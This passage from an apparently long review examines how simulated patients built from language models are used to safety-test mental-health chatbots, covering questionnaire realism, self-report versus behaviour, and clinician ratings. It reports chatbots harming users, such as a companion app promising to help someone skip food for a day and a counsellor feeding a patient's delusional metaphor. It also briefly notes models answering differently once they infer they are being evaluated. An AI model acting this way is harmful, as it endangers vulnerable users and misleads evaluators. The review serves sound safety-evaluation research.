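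| Counsellor | Dropouts after session 1 (of 30) | Adverse outcomes after session 1 (harmful counsellor = 1) | Total adverse outcomes, all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Basic | 17 | 0.73 | 217 |
| Gemini MI | 12 | 0.74 | 262 |
| Character.AI | 13 | 0.73 | 268 |
| ChatGPT MI | 8 | 0.82 | 362 |
| Booklet | 2 | 0.68 | 489 |

A patient who leaves after the first session has one simulated week in which an adverse outcome can occur, while a patient who stays has up to four. The study adds up the outcomes for each patient and describes no adjustment for the number of sessions, so a counsellor could lower its total by driving patients away. The booklet had the fewest adverse outcomes after session 1, when every counsellor still had 30 patients, and the most by the end, when it had kept far more of them. The published coefficients and p-values also imply a total of about 200 for the counsellor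 designed to do harm, which would make it the safest by the measure that put ChatGPT Basic first.

Some of the other differences are harder to dismiss. Character.AI's patients had 13 episodes of severe psychological breakdown, such as losing touch with reality, while Gemini MI's had 2, even though these two counsellors lost similar numbers of patients after the first session. Character.AI and the booklet each had four patient suicides, ChatGPT Basic had three, and the two counsellors with special instructions had one each. These numbers are too small to establish a statistical difference between the counsellors.

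The booklet's total of 489 adverse outcomes may also be unrealistically high. Even if all 30 readers had completed all four sessions, it would mean at least four per reader per week. The raters found the individual events believable, but they did not judge how often such events happen to real people. The language model that generated the events had instructions to pick plausible adverse events from a list, which may have made it more likely to produce some.

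### What the questionnaires can support

Because of the circularity problem, neither set of questionnaires can show that the personas resemble real people. In the alcohol study, the problem also affects the safety results. After an insult, the simulator raises the patient's hopelessness because it has learned that insults hurt. It then passes the new value to a model that has learned that hopeless people are more likely to relapse or attempt suicide. Real patients may react this way, but the result depends on the models' assumptions about patients, which the study does not test against patient data. The Replika test is less exposed to this problem because its judge model labelled the app's replies, not how the persona felt afterwards.

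Juneja and Lomidze used the questionnaires as a sanity check that the personas' answers broadly fit the condition. This modest standard is reasonable, since they describe the personas as abstractions suited to "controlled stress testing rather than replicating real users". However, in the caption to their table of scores, they write that the scores confirm "construct validity", which goes well beyond a sanity check. They also gave the questionnaires before the conversations began, so the scores could not show whether a persona drifted later.

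Steenstra and colleagues defend their test similarly. They regard it as a screening step before studies with people, and say it can reveal dangerous behaviour but cannot prove that a chatbot is safe. They argue that a chatbot that reinforces a simulated patient's delusions could do the same to a human, and that this matters more than whether the patient was perfectly realistic.

That argument works for many of the failures in these two studies. A companion app should not promise to help someone go a whole day without food, and a real person could easily send the message that prompted that promise. The argument is weaker for the alcohol study's most dramatic example, in which a Character.AI patient compares his depression to a flooded mine and the counsellor debates the layout of the tunnels with him until he says that he no longer has fingers or a self. One rater, a clinician, noted that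 people with psychosis do sometimes ramble in metaphors. But both sides kept this exchange going, and another rater had already seen two AIs get stuck in a loop over a metaphor. A human patient might have changed the subject or logged off much sooner. Researchers could test how much the simulator contributed by giving the same counsellor a few opening messages from real patients in similar distress and checking whether it still takes up the metaphor.

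## Whether a persona's answers resemble real people's answers and predict its behaviour

The Replika and alcohol studies checked whether a persona's total score passed a cut-off or matched its card. A persona can pass either check with a pattern of answers that real patients rarely give. It can also report severe depression on a form and then chat like someone who isn't depressed. Researchers have studied the first problem by comparing simulated and human answers item by item, and the second by comparing language models' self-reports with their behaviour.

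### Two patients who score 18

Suppose Tom and Ruth both score 18 on the PHQ-9, in the moderately severe band. Tom answers 2 ("more than half the days") to all nine items. Ruth answers 3 ("nearly every day") to the six items on low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep, low energy, disturbed appetite and worthlessness, and 0 ("not at all") to the three on poor concentration, restlessness or slowness, and thoughts of death.

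A chatbot should treat Tom and Ruth differently. Tom thinks about death or self-harm on most days, so a chatbot that never asks about suicide would miss something serious. Asking Ruth would be sensible too, but her honest answer is no, and the chatbot would be wrong to keep treating her as suicidal. Testers need patients like both of them, and they can't tell from a total of 18 which kind the simulator has produced.

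### Simulated and human answers with the same total

*The Average Patient* compares 17 language models with real respondents on eight questionnaires. The human PHQ-9 answers come from 41,714 adults in an American health survey, and the GAD-7 answers from 31,132 adults in another. The other questionnaires cover general distress, bodily symptoms, obsessions and compulsions, eating disorders and post-traumatic stress. Each model received a one-line persona, such as a person with moderately severe depression, and completed each questionnaire 50 times under each set of instructions.

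Sicker people have more symptoms, so the researchers compared each simulated form only with forms from real people who had the same total. They measured variety as the average distance between two such forms:

$$D(t) = \mathbb{E}\sum_k |X_k - X'_k|$$

Here $X_k$ and $X'_k$ are the answers to item $k$ on two forms drawn at random from those with total $t$. Tom and Ruth differ by 1 point on six items and by 2 points on three, so the distance between them is 12. The distance between two copies of Tom is 0.

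Across the questionnaires, simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than those of real respondents with the same total score. On the PHQ-9, the clearest difference was in how often respondents reported not having a symptom. At totals from 15 to 24, real people answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the items, and simulated patients to at most 4.5%. At least 99% of the simulated forms reported all of the first eight symptoms, compared with 47–62% of the human ones.

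The simulations do not seem to resemble people with diagnosed depression any more closely than they resemble survey respondents, most of whom are not psychiatric patients. The study includes 2,359 older adults in rural China who were joining a depression trial, and they were even less likely to report all nine symptoms than American survey respondents with the same total scores (2.5% against 5.0%).

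The researchers used data from university students to test whether everyone who imitates a patient reports every symptom. The students had filled in a questionnaire on post-traumatic symptoms; 69 had suffered a psychological or physical injury, and 39 were pretending to have had one in order to win a tuition discount. The pretenders answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total scores, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the models played an injured student, they gave that answer at most 0.37 times as often. This small study suggests that people who fake an illness know to leave some symptoms out.

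### Why simulated patients are so alike

The study's explanation is that a model answers each item at the level typical of the severity on the card. For depression, it would score every item 1 if the card says "mild", 2 if it says "moderate" and 3 if it says "severe", giving totals of 9, 18 and 27. Tom's answers exactly match this prediction for moderate depression.

The models came fairly close to this pattern. Their median totals were 12 for mild, 17 for moderate, 21 for moderately severe and 25 for severe depression. The first three are each one band too high, the same error as in the earlier invented example of four personas. Two of the models scored above the mild band at least 94% of the time even when they received only a description of mild disruption to daily life, with no severity word. The high scores therefore don't seem to come only from models reasonably reading "mild depression"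 as a diagnosis, which usually goes with a score of at least 10.

A second part of the explanation, the information budget, sets a limit on how much a group of personas can differ. Their answers can vary because the cards contain different information or because the model answers partly at random. The researchers express this with entropy, which measures variety in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit):

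$$H(A) \leq \sum_{k} H(A_k \mid C) + I(A; C)$$

The left side is the variety among completed forms $A$. The sum on the right is the randomness left in each answer $A_k$ once the card $C$ is fixed, and $I(A; C)$ is the information the card contributes to the answers. A card that only names one of four severities contributes at most 2 bits. The models' answers also contained little randomness, averaging 0.29 to 0.73 bits per item, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 for real people with the same totals. Over nine items, a model can therefore produce at most the equivalent of 6 to 97 equally likely forms per card. The same calculation gives about 1,300 to 12,500 for real people.

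Adding randomness makes the models' answers more varied but weakens the links between symptoms. Among real people with the same total, for example, those who sleep badly also tend to be tired. When the researchers randomly moved the models' answers up or down until the forms were as varied as human ones, these links almost disappeared. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of links as in the survey, the models scored between 0.13 and 0.61 before the change and between 0.01 and 0.12 after it. Samples of real people scored between 0.53 and 0.77.

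### Which remedies helped

The researchers tried several changes to the prompt with seven of the models. They also used two published sets of personas: TalkDep's 12 depression personas, which its designers wrote with clinical psychologists, and 400 of the counselling intake forms in CACTUS. The table gives the median across the seven models.

| What the model received | Variety (real respondents = 100) | "Not at all" answers |
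|---|---|---|
| One-line persona | 16 | 0.0% |
| The same with a short biography | 23 | 0.0% |
| The same with a reminder that people differ | 29 | 0.1% |
| A target total instead of a severity | 35 | 0.2% |
| CACTUS intake form | 39 | 1.1% |
| TalkDep persona | 41 | 0.0% |
| Five real answer sheets as examples | 48 | 0.5% |
| Real respondents | 100 | 9.9% |

None of the 52 combinations of model and settings the researchers tried reached more than 57% of the variety among real people. Larger models and more reasoning did not reliably help, and a biography giving a name, an age, a job and a source of stress barely helped. Persona cards for safety tests often consist largely of such details, which make a patient more vivid but don't specify which symptoms the patient has.

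The choice of cards made a much larger difference to suicidal thoughts. At total scores from 15 to 24, 42% of real respondents reported some thoughts of death or self-harm. The figure was 84–100% with the one-line persona (depending on the model), 32–72% with TalkDep and 0–20% with CACTUS. Switching card sets could therefore take a tester from a group in which nearly everyone reports such thoughts to one in which hardly anyone does, while the depression scores stay in the same range.

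The method that worked best gave the simulator one real person's nine answers as private background and had it put them into words. The researchers tried this in simulated interviews with a fixed question for each symptom, and a second model scored the transcripts. The simulated patients showed half to two-thirds of the variety in the real profiles, and their item scores correlated at 0.70 to 0.83 with the answers they were given. A tester without patient data can generate profiles from a statistical model of survey answers, which restored a similar amount of variety. But the standard model treats symptoms as unrelated once overall severity is fixed, so it loses some of the links between them.

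The interviews also show that a bad diagnostic tool can go unnoticed when the patients are too uniform. The researchers tested the interviewer and the scoring model together as a diagnostic system. Patients with real profiles lacked 18.8% of the first eight symptoms. For these patients, the system correctly judged whether a symptom was present 96–98% of the time, while a system that always reported every symptom would have been right 81% of the time. Patients given only a severity level had almost no absent symptoms, so testing on them could not have distinguished the two systems.

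### When high consistency is a warning sign

A high Cronbach's alpha normally counts in a questionnaire's favour. Its formula shows why it can mislead when a simulator fills in the form:

$$\alpha = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

$K$ is the number of items, $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of item $k$ and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the total. Suppose three personas fill in the PHQ-9, one answering 1 throughout, one 2 and one 3. If each item has variance $v$, the total is nine times any single item, so its variance is $81v$. Alpha is then $\frac{9}{8}(1 - \frac{9v}{81v}) = 1$, the maximum, even though each persona's nine answers only repeat a single judgement of severity. An alpha well above the figure for real people with a similar spread of severity is therefore a reason to look at the individual answers.

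*The reliability illusion in synthetic patients* (Shen and Han, 2026) found that simulated patients' answers were highly consistent but unrealistic. As *The Average Patient* describes the study, Shen and Han gave personas of different severities to four open-weight models and compared their PHQ-9 and GAD-7 answers with those from the same two American surveys. On most PHQ-9 items, simulated and real respondents with comparable scores gave systematically different answers. The models also failed a test of scalar invariance, which checks whether the same level of illness leads to the same expected answers in both groups. Without scalar invariance, a score of 15 may represent different amounts of depression in a simulator and a person.

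This problem was already known outside psychiatry. *The Average Patient* cites *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours* (Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow, 2024), which found that models reproduced the answers of groups better than those of individuals. The simulated respondents were too similar to one another and too consistent.

One cause is that a simulator relies heavily on its card. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found that, for 11 questions about social and political attitudes, the details on a card explained 9–24% of the variation in real people's answers and 41–91% of the variation in GPT-5-mini's. On income redistribution, the figures were 9% and 71%. Human answers contain more random error, but this could explain the gap only if their reliability were between 0.11 and 0.33, which would make them close to useless as measurements. Two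 people with the same age, job and education can disagree for reasons that aren't on any card, and the simulator has little other information to use.

### Self-report and behaviour without a persona

Realistic answers are of little use in a safety test if they don't predict how the persona behaves. Most research on whether answers predict behaviour has asked models about themselves, without assigning a persona. The results concern a model's default character, so they don't carry over directly to simulated patients, but they show several ways self-report can fail.

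In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires on self-regulation and the Big Five personality traits, then had them do tasks that measure behaviour. One task was a card game about risk. Another tested whether a model would change its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing a user's opposing opinion. Personality predicts some of this behaviour in people. For example, agreeable people tend to conform more. In the models, only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, about what chance would give. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82% of its links in the human direction.

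In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues report a similar failure for 17 models on tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores were moderately reliable but did not match the models' behaviour, and sometimes correlated negatively with it.

These failures might come from using traits that describe people rather than language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, therefore wrote 300 new items about model behaviours, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. The 25 models answered each item 30 times, and their answers formed five scales with excellent internal consistency (alphas of at least 0.93). Contreras then had 151 people and three judge models rate the same models' replies to ordinary requests. The people and the judge models agreed moderately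 with each other (an average correlation of 0.51), but the models' self-reports were almost unrelated to the human ratings (0.09). Only verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40.

Models' self-reported responsiveness (how well they adapt to and engage with the user) correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, with no correction for testing several traits), and 25 models are too few to rule out that all three measures reflect one shared trait. Still, the result points to a risk for persona tests. If a judge model confirms that a persona sounds as depressed as its questionnaire indicates, the two may agree because language models share an idea of how depression sounds, and a human reader might disagree with both.

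### Shared causes and answers left in the conversation

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *The Personality Illusion*, argues that the earlier test was too hard. Even in people, broad traits predict specific actions weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. The models had also answered the questionnaire in one conversation and done the tasks in another. The new study kept both in the same conversation and asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards the specific task, such as whether they intended to flip cards carefully in the card game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

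When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation was 0.40 across risk-taking, honesty and conforming to the user's opinion. The Big Five still predicted nothing. The researchers then moved the questions to a separate conversation.

| Behaviour | Correlation in the same conversation | In separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
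| Conforming to the user's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two reasons why self-report and behaviour can agree. The first is a common cause, such as training that shaped both. In that case, the agreement should persist when the questionnaire and the task are given in separate conversations, as it mostly did for honesty. The second is that the questionnaire itself influences the behaviour, because the model's earlier answers remain in its context, the text it reads before it writes. For conformity, the agreement disappeared once those answers were no longer in the context. A common cause need not make a self-report true, however. In a fourth task, on social bias, models that expressed a stronger intention to be unbiased made more stereotyped associations, whether or not the questionnaire was in the same conversation.

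A tester can easily make a persona's answers agree with its behaviour by accident. If a simulator marks "nearly every day" for the item on hopelessness and then talks to the chatbot in the same context, its answer acts as an extra instruction to sound hopeless. The questionnaire will then predict the conversation well, but a simulator that never filled it in might behave differently.

### Self-report and behaviour with an assigned persona

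Three studies tested assigned personas, which are closer to what safety testers use. Han and colleagues also told models to be agreeable, then tested whether questionnaire scores or behaviour indicated that a model had this persona. Each rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds of the agreeable persona by at least 36. For conforming to the user, the multiplier was only about 0.95 to 1.4, depending on the prompt, where 1 means no information. Models given a persona high in self-regulation described themselves as more disciplined but did not take reliably fewer risks. That persona raised conscientiousness scores even more than self-regulation scores, so the questionnaires did not isolate the assigned trait.

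*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 11 everyday decisions, selected because people's choices in them had matched their self-reported traits. Most of the models expressed an assigned persona more consistently in questionnaires than in these decisions. However, a close match between self-report and decisions can be misleading. One very small model with no assigned persona had a smaller gap between the two than people did, because it scored near the middle of the scale on everything.

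Kocielnik and colleagues gave their models 30 varied character descriptions. In three-quarters of the combinations of model and task, self-reports became more consistent from one conversation to the next. But nine of the 11 models had shown no reliable link between self-report and behaviour in separate conversations, and the personas did not restore that link in any of the nine. For honesty, the correlation between self-report and behaviour fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

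These experiments differ considerably from simulating a patient. A general character description gives little information about how someone would play a particular card game, but a patient card for someone with depression often specifies how they talk. Writing a hopeless message is also more like filling in a hopelessness questionnaire than flipping cards is. The link between answers and behaviour may therefore be stronger for clinical personas, but the hopeless action-stage patients in the alcohol study are a reason not to assume so.

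### Recognising the questionnaire

The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 are widely published, so a model may recognise them and adjust its answers. Salecha and colleagues found that models gave more socially desirable answers to Big Five questionnaires once they could infer they were being evaluated, according to a summary in *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026). A model simulating a patient might play down symptoms to appear healthy or exaggerate them to make the portrayal convincing, so it is unclear which way its scores would shift.

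The results in *The Average Patient* fit exaggeration better, but the models probably don't exaggerate mainly because they recognise the whole form. When the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini one item at a time, it reported as many symptoms as on the full form. Warning the models that such questionnaires can detect exaggeration reduced the average number of symptoms they reported by less than 0.5.

### A better questionnaire check

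A questionnaire is more informative if personas that should score low also complete it. For each depressed persona, a tester can write a twin with the same biography but no depression, and another with a different condition, such as an alcohol problem. All three then complete questionnaires on depression, anxiety and drinking. If the healthy twin scores 15 on the PHQ-9, the simulator is adding symptoms of depression to an ordinary life history.

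Each card should go through every questionnaire many times, each time in a new conversation with the items shuffled. The tester can then compare how much the completed forms vary within one card and between cards. If forms from ten cards for depressed patients differ no more than repeated runs of a single card, the ten cards in effect simulate one patient. Running ten such cards and two twins of each through three questionnaires 20 times produces 1,800 short forms, which takes little compute compared with a safety test with thousands of long conversations.

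Repeated runs cannot show whether a persona's answers are realistic, so the tester also needs human data. Both American surveys are public, so the tester can select real questionnaires with the same total scores as the simulated ones. The tester can then compare the share of "not at all" answers, the share of questionnaires that report every symptom, how much the questionnaires differ from one another, and how particular symptoms are related. Adults in a general survey may differ from people who confide in a chatbot, so item-level data from patients or distressed chatbot users would be a better standard where such data exist.

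To find out whether the answers predict behaviour, the tester should keep the questionnaire out of the persona's conversation with the chatbot. A scorer who has seen neither the persona card nor the completed questionnaire can then rate the persona's messages on the same nine symptoms. A human should score at least some of the transcripts, since two language models may agree for reasons unrelated to the persona's symptoms. The comparison should go item by item, because totals can match even when individual items differ. If Ruth answers that she never thinks about death but hints at it in every third message, her answer to that item doesn't predict her behaviour.

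## What clinicians' ratings of simulated patients show

Many teams ask clinicians to evaluate personas because a questionnaire can't show whether a persona writes like a patient. They use several methods, each of which measures something different.

| Design | What the raters do | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Card review | Read the persona card before any conversation | Could this person exist? |
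| Realism rating | Score the patient in a finished conversation | Does this patient seem lifelike to the rater? |
| Recovering the card | Judge severity or another trait from the conversation alone | Did the simulator convey what the card specifies? |
| Blind comparison | Decide whether a patient is real or simulated | Can readers tell them apart? |
| Shared rubric | Score the chatbot on the judge model's criteria | Does the judge model grade as clinicians would? |

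Card review takes the least effort, but a plausible card does not guarantee a realistic performance. In *PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026), ten people with a background in psychology reviewed 40 cards for therapy clients with depression or anxiety and rated their clinical plausibility at 4.43 out of 5 on average. In conversation, the full PatientAct simulator scored 4.15 for realism. When the researchers put the whole card into the prompt instead of releasing its contents gradually, the score fell to 3.27.

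### How VERA-MH built its simulated users

The most thorough use of clinicians so far is in VERA-MH, the test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Clinicians at Spring Health, the mental healthcare company where its developers work, wrote the first ten persona cards from their own experience. Each card sets the persona's levels of suicide risk and disclosure, meaning how openly the persona talks about suicidal thoughts.

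The concept paper by Belli and colleagues described the early simulated users as "too direct and forthcoming" to be realistic. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) reports that they also wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, put their moods between asterisks like stage directions, and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers revised the prompts so that the writing style would suit the persona. They also instructed the simulated users to leave if the chatbot seemed to have nothing more to offer, and many then ended the conversation in apparent frustration.

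Fifteen licensed clinicians rated the realism of an early set of simulated users at an average of 4.1 out of 5, but the rating came from a single question. A later study scored the users' problems separately from their way of talking, and the scores were lower.

### Realistic problems, less realistic conversation

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten original cards with three simulators and three chatbots. Each combination produced one conversation of up to 20 turns, for 90 in total. Six clinicians with 8 to 21 years of experience took part, and three rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot it came from. After scoring the chatbot, they answered four questions about the simulated user. The researchers discarded one rater's answers to these questions because that rater had helped write the cards.

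| Question about the simulated user | Result |
|---|---|
| How realistic is the user as someone with mental health concerns? (1–5) | Mean 3.43, median 4 |
| How realistic is the user's way of communicating? (1–5) | Mean 2.89, median 3 |
| Does the clinician's rating of suicide risk match the card? | Yes in 71.6% of 208 ratings |
| Does the clinician's rating of disclosure match the card? | Yes in 36.5% of 178 ratings |

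The raters complained most that the users repeated themselves. The developers have since given the simulators a memory of their earlier statements, which seems to help. With the same ten cards, the average communication score also varied by simulator, from 2.52 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 3.21 for Gemini 3.

Clinicians' ratings of suicide risk differed from the level specified on the simulated patient's card in 59 cases, and in 53 of those the clinicians saw less risk. Their rating is therefore a safer label for the conversation than the card's.

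Clinicians' ratings of disclosure matched the cards 36.5% of the time, which is very weak evidence that the instructions about disclosure had any effect. Clinicians rated about 27% of users as low in disclosure, 45% as moderate and 27% as high. Even if these ratings were unrelated to the cards, a third would match if the cards were split evenly between the three levels, and between 27% and 45% would match with any other split. The errors went in both directions, with 58 ratings higher than the card and 55 lower, so the simulators were not simply too open. Clinicians may also have disagreed about what counts as moderate disclosure.

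Only 4 of 270 clinician ratings faulted a chatbot for failing to notice signs of risk. This is limited evidence about chatbots because the cards did not reliably produce users who hold back, who are the hardest to assess. Bentley and colleagues accept that this problem reduces confidence in the test's ability to represent different levels of disclosure.

### Agreement about the chatbot's safety

The study's main results are about the chatbots. Clinicians and judge models rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, including whether the chatbot guided the user to human help. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha (unrelated to Cronbach's alpha), which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows more than two raters. Alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians. It was 0.81 between the main judge model, GPT-4o, and the clinicians' majority verdict, and between 0.77 and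 0.82 for three other judge models.

This is good evidence that a judge model can stand in for these clinicians on most ratings, but depending on the model, the judges missed 15–23% of the cases in which the clinicians' verdict was "high potential for harm". The clinicians' most common disagreement with each other was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale, partly because a different answer to a single item can move a rating from one end to the other.

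None of this shows that the simulated users were realistic. GPT-4o and the clinicians might even agree more if the users were less realistic. They agreed more closely on conversations in which the user was highly open or at imminent risk, although these groups were small. If every simulated user announced their intentions in the first message, the chatbot's replies would be easier to grade and alpha would probably rise.

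Bentley and colleagues all work for Spring Health and hold equity in it, and the six clinicians who rated the conversations also work there. Shared training and company guidelines may have made the raters agree more than outsiders would. The researchers acknowledge this, and they have published the conversations and ratings, so an independent team could have the same transcripts rated again.

### Can readers spot a simulated patient?

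VERA-MH's raters, like those in the alcohol study, saw no real conversations to compare with the simulated ones. Blind comparisons avoid this problem by showing raters both simulated and human patients without saying which are which.

Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, recruited 50 psychology undergraduates to judge whether a patient was a person or a computer. Each student read 20 excerpts from medical interviews. In half of the excerpts the patient was a person, and in the other half GPT-4o answered the same questions. Half the students received a hint that computers tend to write more formally, avoid "um" and repeat words less. The published counts correspond to 47 students, 23 without the hint and 24 with it.

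| | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients labelled as simulated | 32.2% | 51.7% |
| Human patients labelled as simulated | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| All answers correct | 55.0% | 68.1% |

The paper concludes that the simulated patients passed the Turing test, because students identified them less than half the time. But the students without the hint answered "human" for 73% of all the excerpts, and someone who answered "human" every time would identify no simulated patients, however robotic they were. The gap between the first two rows is more informative, and it was 10 percentage points without the hint and 36 with it. The simulated patients therefore differed noticeably from the human ones, but most students didn't know what to look for until they received three or four sentences of advice.

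The human "patients" in this test were doctors acting as people with respiratory problems, and the excerpts were transcripts of speech. A missing "um" is a useful clue that a patient is simulated in transcribed speech, but it would reveal little in a typed chat. The study cannot show whether a psychiatrist would recognise a simulated user with depression.

*MATRIX* (Lim, He and colleagues, 2025) tests chatbots that take medical histories, using a patient simulator called PatBot. In a workshop, 13 members of the public compared four pairs of conversations about bone medication, each pair with one real patient and one simulated patient. Most of them chose the simulated patient as more realistic in three of the four pairs. Their reasons conflicted, since some thought real patients keep their answers short and others expected them to ramble.

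Four pairs are too few to show that PatBot is realistic, but they suggest that real patients would not automatically get 5 out of 5. Nobody therefore knows how far VERA-MH's 2.89 for communication falls below what real patients would score. Little other evidence supported PatBot's realism. One researcher, a specialist in human factors rather than medicine, chose its language model by ranking 28 transcripts. MATRIX also involved ten clinicians, but they checked the judge model, using dialogues in which another language model wrote both sides.

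### People and judge models prefer different simulators

Since clinicians' time is expensive, developers would like a judge model to rate both the simulated patients and the chatbot. PatientAct shows why this is risky. Simulated therapy clients often reveal everything at once and accept whatever the therapist suggests, and PatientAct was designed to fix this.

PatientAct gives each memory on the card a trust threshold. The client's trust starts at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4 and rises or falls with each of the therapist's replies. The client can share everyday symptoms early, but painful memories require more trust. If the therapist asks about a painful memory too soon, the simulator may give a minimal answer, change the subject or push back.

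Sabour and colleagues compared PatientAct with three earlier simulators, all of which used GPT-4o and talked to the same simulated therapist for 15 turns. The ten people who had reviewed the cards rated 80 conversations, with three people rating each one, without knowing which simulator had produced it. GPT-5.4 rated those conversations and 80 more on the same criteria.

| Simulator | Pace of disclosure (people / judge) | Resistance (people / judge) | Realism (people / judge) |
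|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-ψ | 3.65 / 4.60 | 3.02 / 2.98 | 3.52 / 3.60 |
| AnnaAgent | 3.50 / 4.05 | 3.08 / 2.92 | 3.37 / 3.23 |
| ConsistentMI | 3.05 / 3.33 | 3.15 / 3.83 | 2.83 / 3.17 |
| PatientAct | 4.15 / 4.42 | 3.82 / 3.25 | 4.15 / 3.85 |

People rated PatientAct highest in all three columns. The judge model rated Patient-ψ highest for pace of disclosure and ConsistentMI highest for resistance. In one case the paper describes, Patient-ψ's client revealed her central fear by the fourth turn and was proposing her own solutions by the middle of the session. AnnaAgent's client never pushed back. Clients like these would make a safety test too easy, because the chatbot would never have to draw out a hidden risk or respond to someone who refuses help.

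The judge was also wrong about one of PatientAct's own components. When the researchers removed the step in which the simulator works out the client's emotional reaction and chooses a behaviour, people gave lower scores on all five criteria and the judge gave higher ones. A developer who relied on the judge would have deleted a step that made the clients seem more realistic to people.

The human ratings are also an imperfect standard. Krippendorff's alpha among the raters was 0.41 to 0.53, and this noise limits how closely any judge could match their scores. The correlation between people and the judge was still low, at 0.09 to 0.37 depending on the criterion. The criteria also favour PatientAct, since its designers built it to improve disclosure and resistance and then asked raters about both. Although the raters had a background in psychology, the paper does not describe them as practising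 clinicians.

### When nearly every score is high

*DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict PatientAct, because its judge model agreed closely with clinicians. DIPSY tests how well chatbots conduct psychiatric interviews. Three licensed clinical psychologists, one with less than a year's experience since qualifying, rated 46 interviews covering 23 disorders. Agreement among the psychologists was 0.86 to 0.92 on Gwet's AC2, which can stay high when most ratings fall in the same category.

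| | Average of majority ratings | Exact matches by the judge model | Exact matches by a judge that always answers 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism of the symptom descriptions | 4.85 | 87% | at least 85% |
| Realism of the conversation | 4.65 | 76% | at least 65% |
| Fidelity to the card | 4.72 | 74% | at least 72% |

The last column follows from the averages, because an average of 4.85 on a scale that stops at 5 requires at least 85% of the ratings to be 5. The judge model therefore did little better than a judge that always gave a 5, except on the realism of the conversation. DIPSY's raters saw only one simulator design and thought nearly all of its patients were good. PatientAct's raters had to distinguish between good and bad simulators, which is a harder test for a judge model and closer to what a developer needs.

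Two choices probably raised DIPSY's scores for conversation. The psychologists worked in South Korea and read machine translations of English interviews, with instructions not to penalise awkward wording caused by the translation, which made unnatural phrasing by the patient hard to notice. The researchers also left out interviews by two weaker chatbots, because these kept repeating questions and drew repetitive answers from the patient. That is fair for rating the simulator alone, but a safety test has to include bad chatbots, and the simulated patients may be less believable when talking to those.

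The more useful part of DIPSY is its separate ratings of realism and fidelity, because a lifelike patient can easily invent a detail that changes the diagnosis. One psychologist's fidelity ratings averaged 3.93, while the others' averaged 4.87 and 4.75. The stricter psychologist counted it as an error when a patient denied having a symptom that the card didn't mention, and the others did not. The judge model rated patients played by Gemini 3.1 Pro as more realistic in conversation than those played by GPT-5.6 Terra (4.89 against 4.67) but less faithful to their cards (4.73 against 4.89).

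In *TalkDep* (Wang, Perez and colleagues, 2025), two clinical psychologists who had not helped design the 12 personas interviewed and rated each one, so they could follow up on anything odd. Their ratings averaged 3.92 out of 5 across seven qualities, with 4.4 for fluency and 3.6 for "humanness". The mildly depressed personas seemed the least human (3.2, against 4.2 for the severely depressed ones). With two raters and three personas at each severity level, this difference could be due to chance. If it holds up, it matters for safety tests because most people with depression are not severely ill.

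In TalkDep, the severely depressed personas scored lower for engagement. Wang and colleagues regard this as realistic because severely depressed people often withdraw, but the same low score could mean that the simulator answered badly. Researchers therefore need to ask raters whether the patient's level of engagement suits the illness, rather than how engaged the patient is.

### Ten believable patients are not a population

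A clinician can judge from one transcript that a simulated patient is implausible, and the complaints about repetition and early disclosure show how useful that is. But ratings of single patients do not reveal a lack of variety across patients. TalkDep's personas got reasonable scores when rated individually, yet *The Average Patient* found that their PHQ-9 answers varied less than half as much as real people's.

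Small sets of personas can also miss some kinds of users. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's distressed users hint at suicide only through jokes. Even if a tester could draw ten personas at random from its distressed users, the chance of including none who do this would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 100 personas, it would be below 1%.

VERA-MH has since grown from 10 cards to 100. Clinicians set the mix of suicide risk at 30% high, 30% medium, 30% low and 10% none. The developers then assigned the other traits, such as age, social isolation and access to care, at random and independently of one another. Language models wrote biographical details and sample phrases, and clinicians checked the final list.

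Drawing traits at random covers many more kinds of user, but it ignores how traits go together in real life. If isolated people are more often at high risk, for example, the set will contain too few people who are both. Clinicians could review the whole set and list the kinds of patient it lacks. The 2026 validation study covered only the original ten cards, so its realism scores don't apply to the new set.

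### Patients in consultations and users of chatbots

Clinicians judge realism by the patients they have seen in consultations, who have made an appointment and are talking to a person who may react. Someone typing to a chatbot needs no appointment and has no person in front of them. Belli and colleagues note that people tend to skip the pleasantries with chatbots and come straight to the point.

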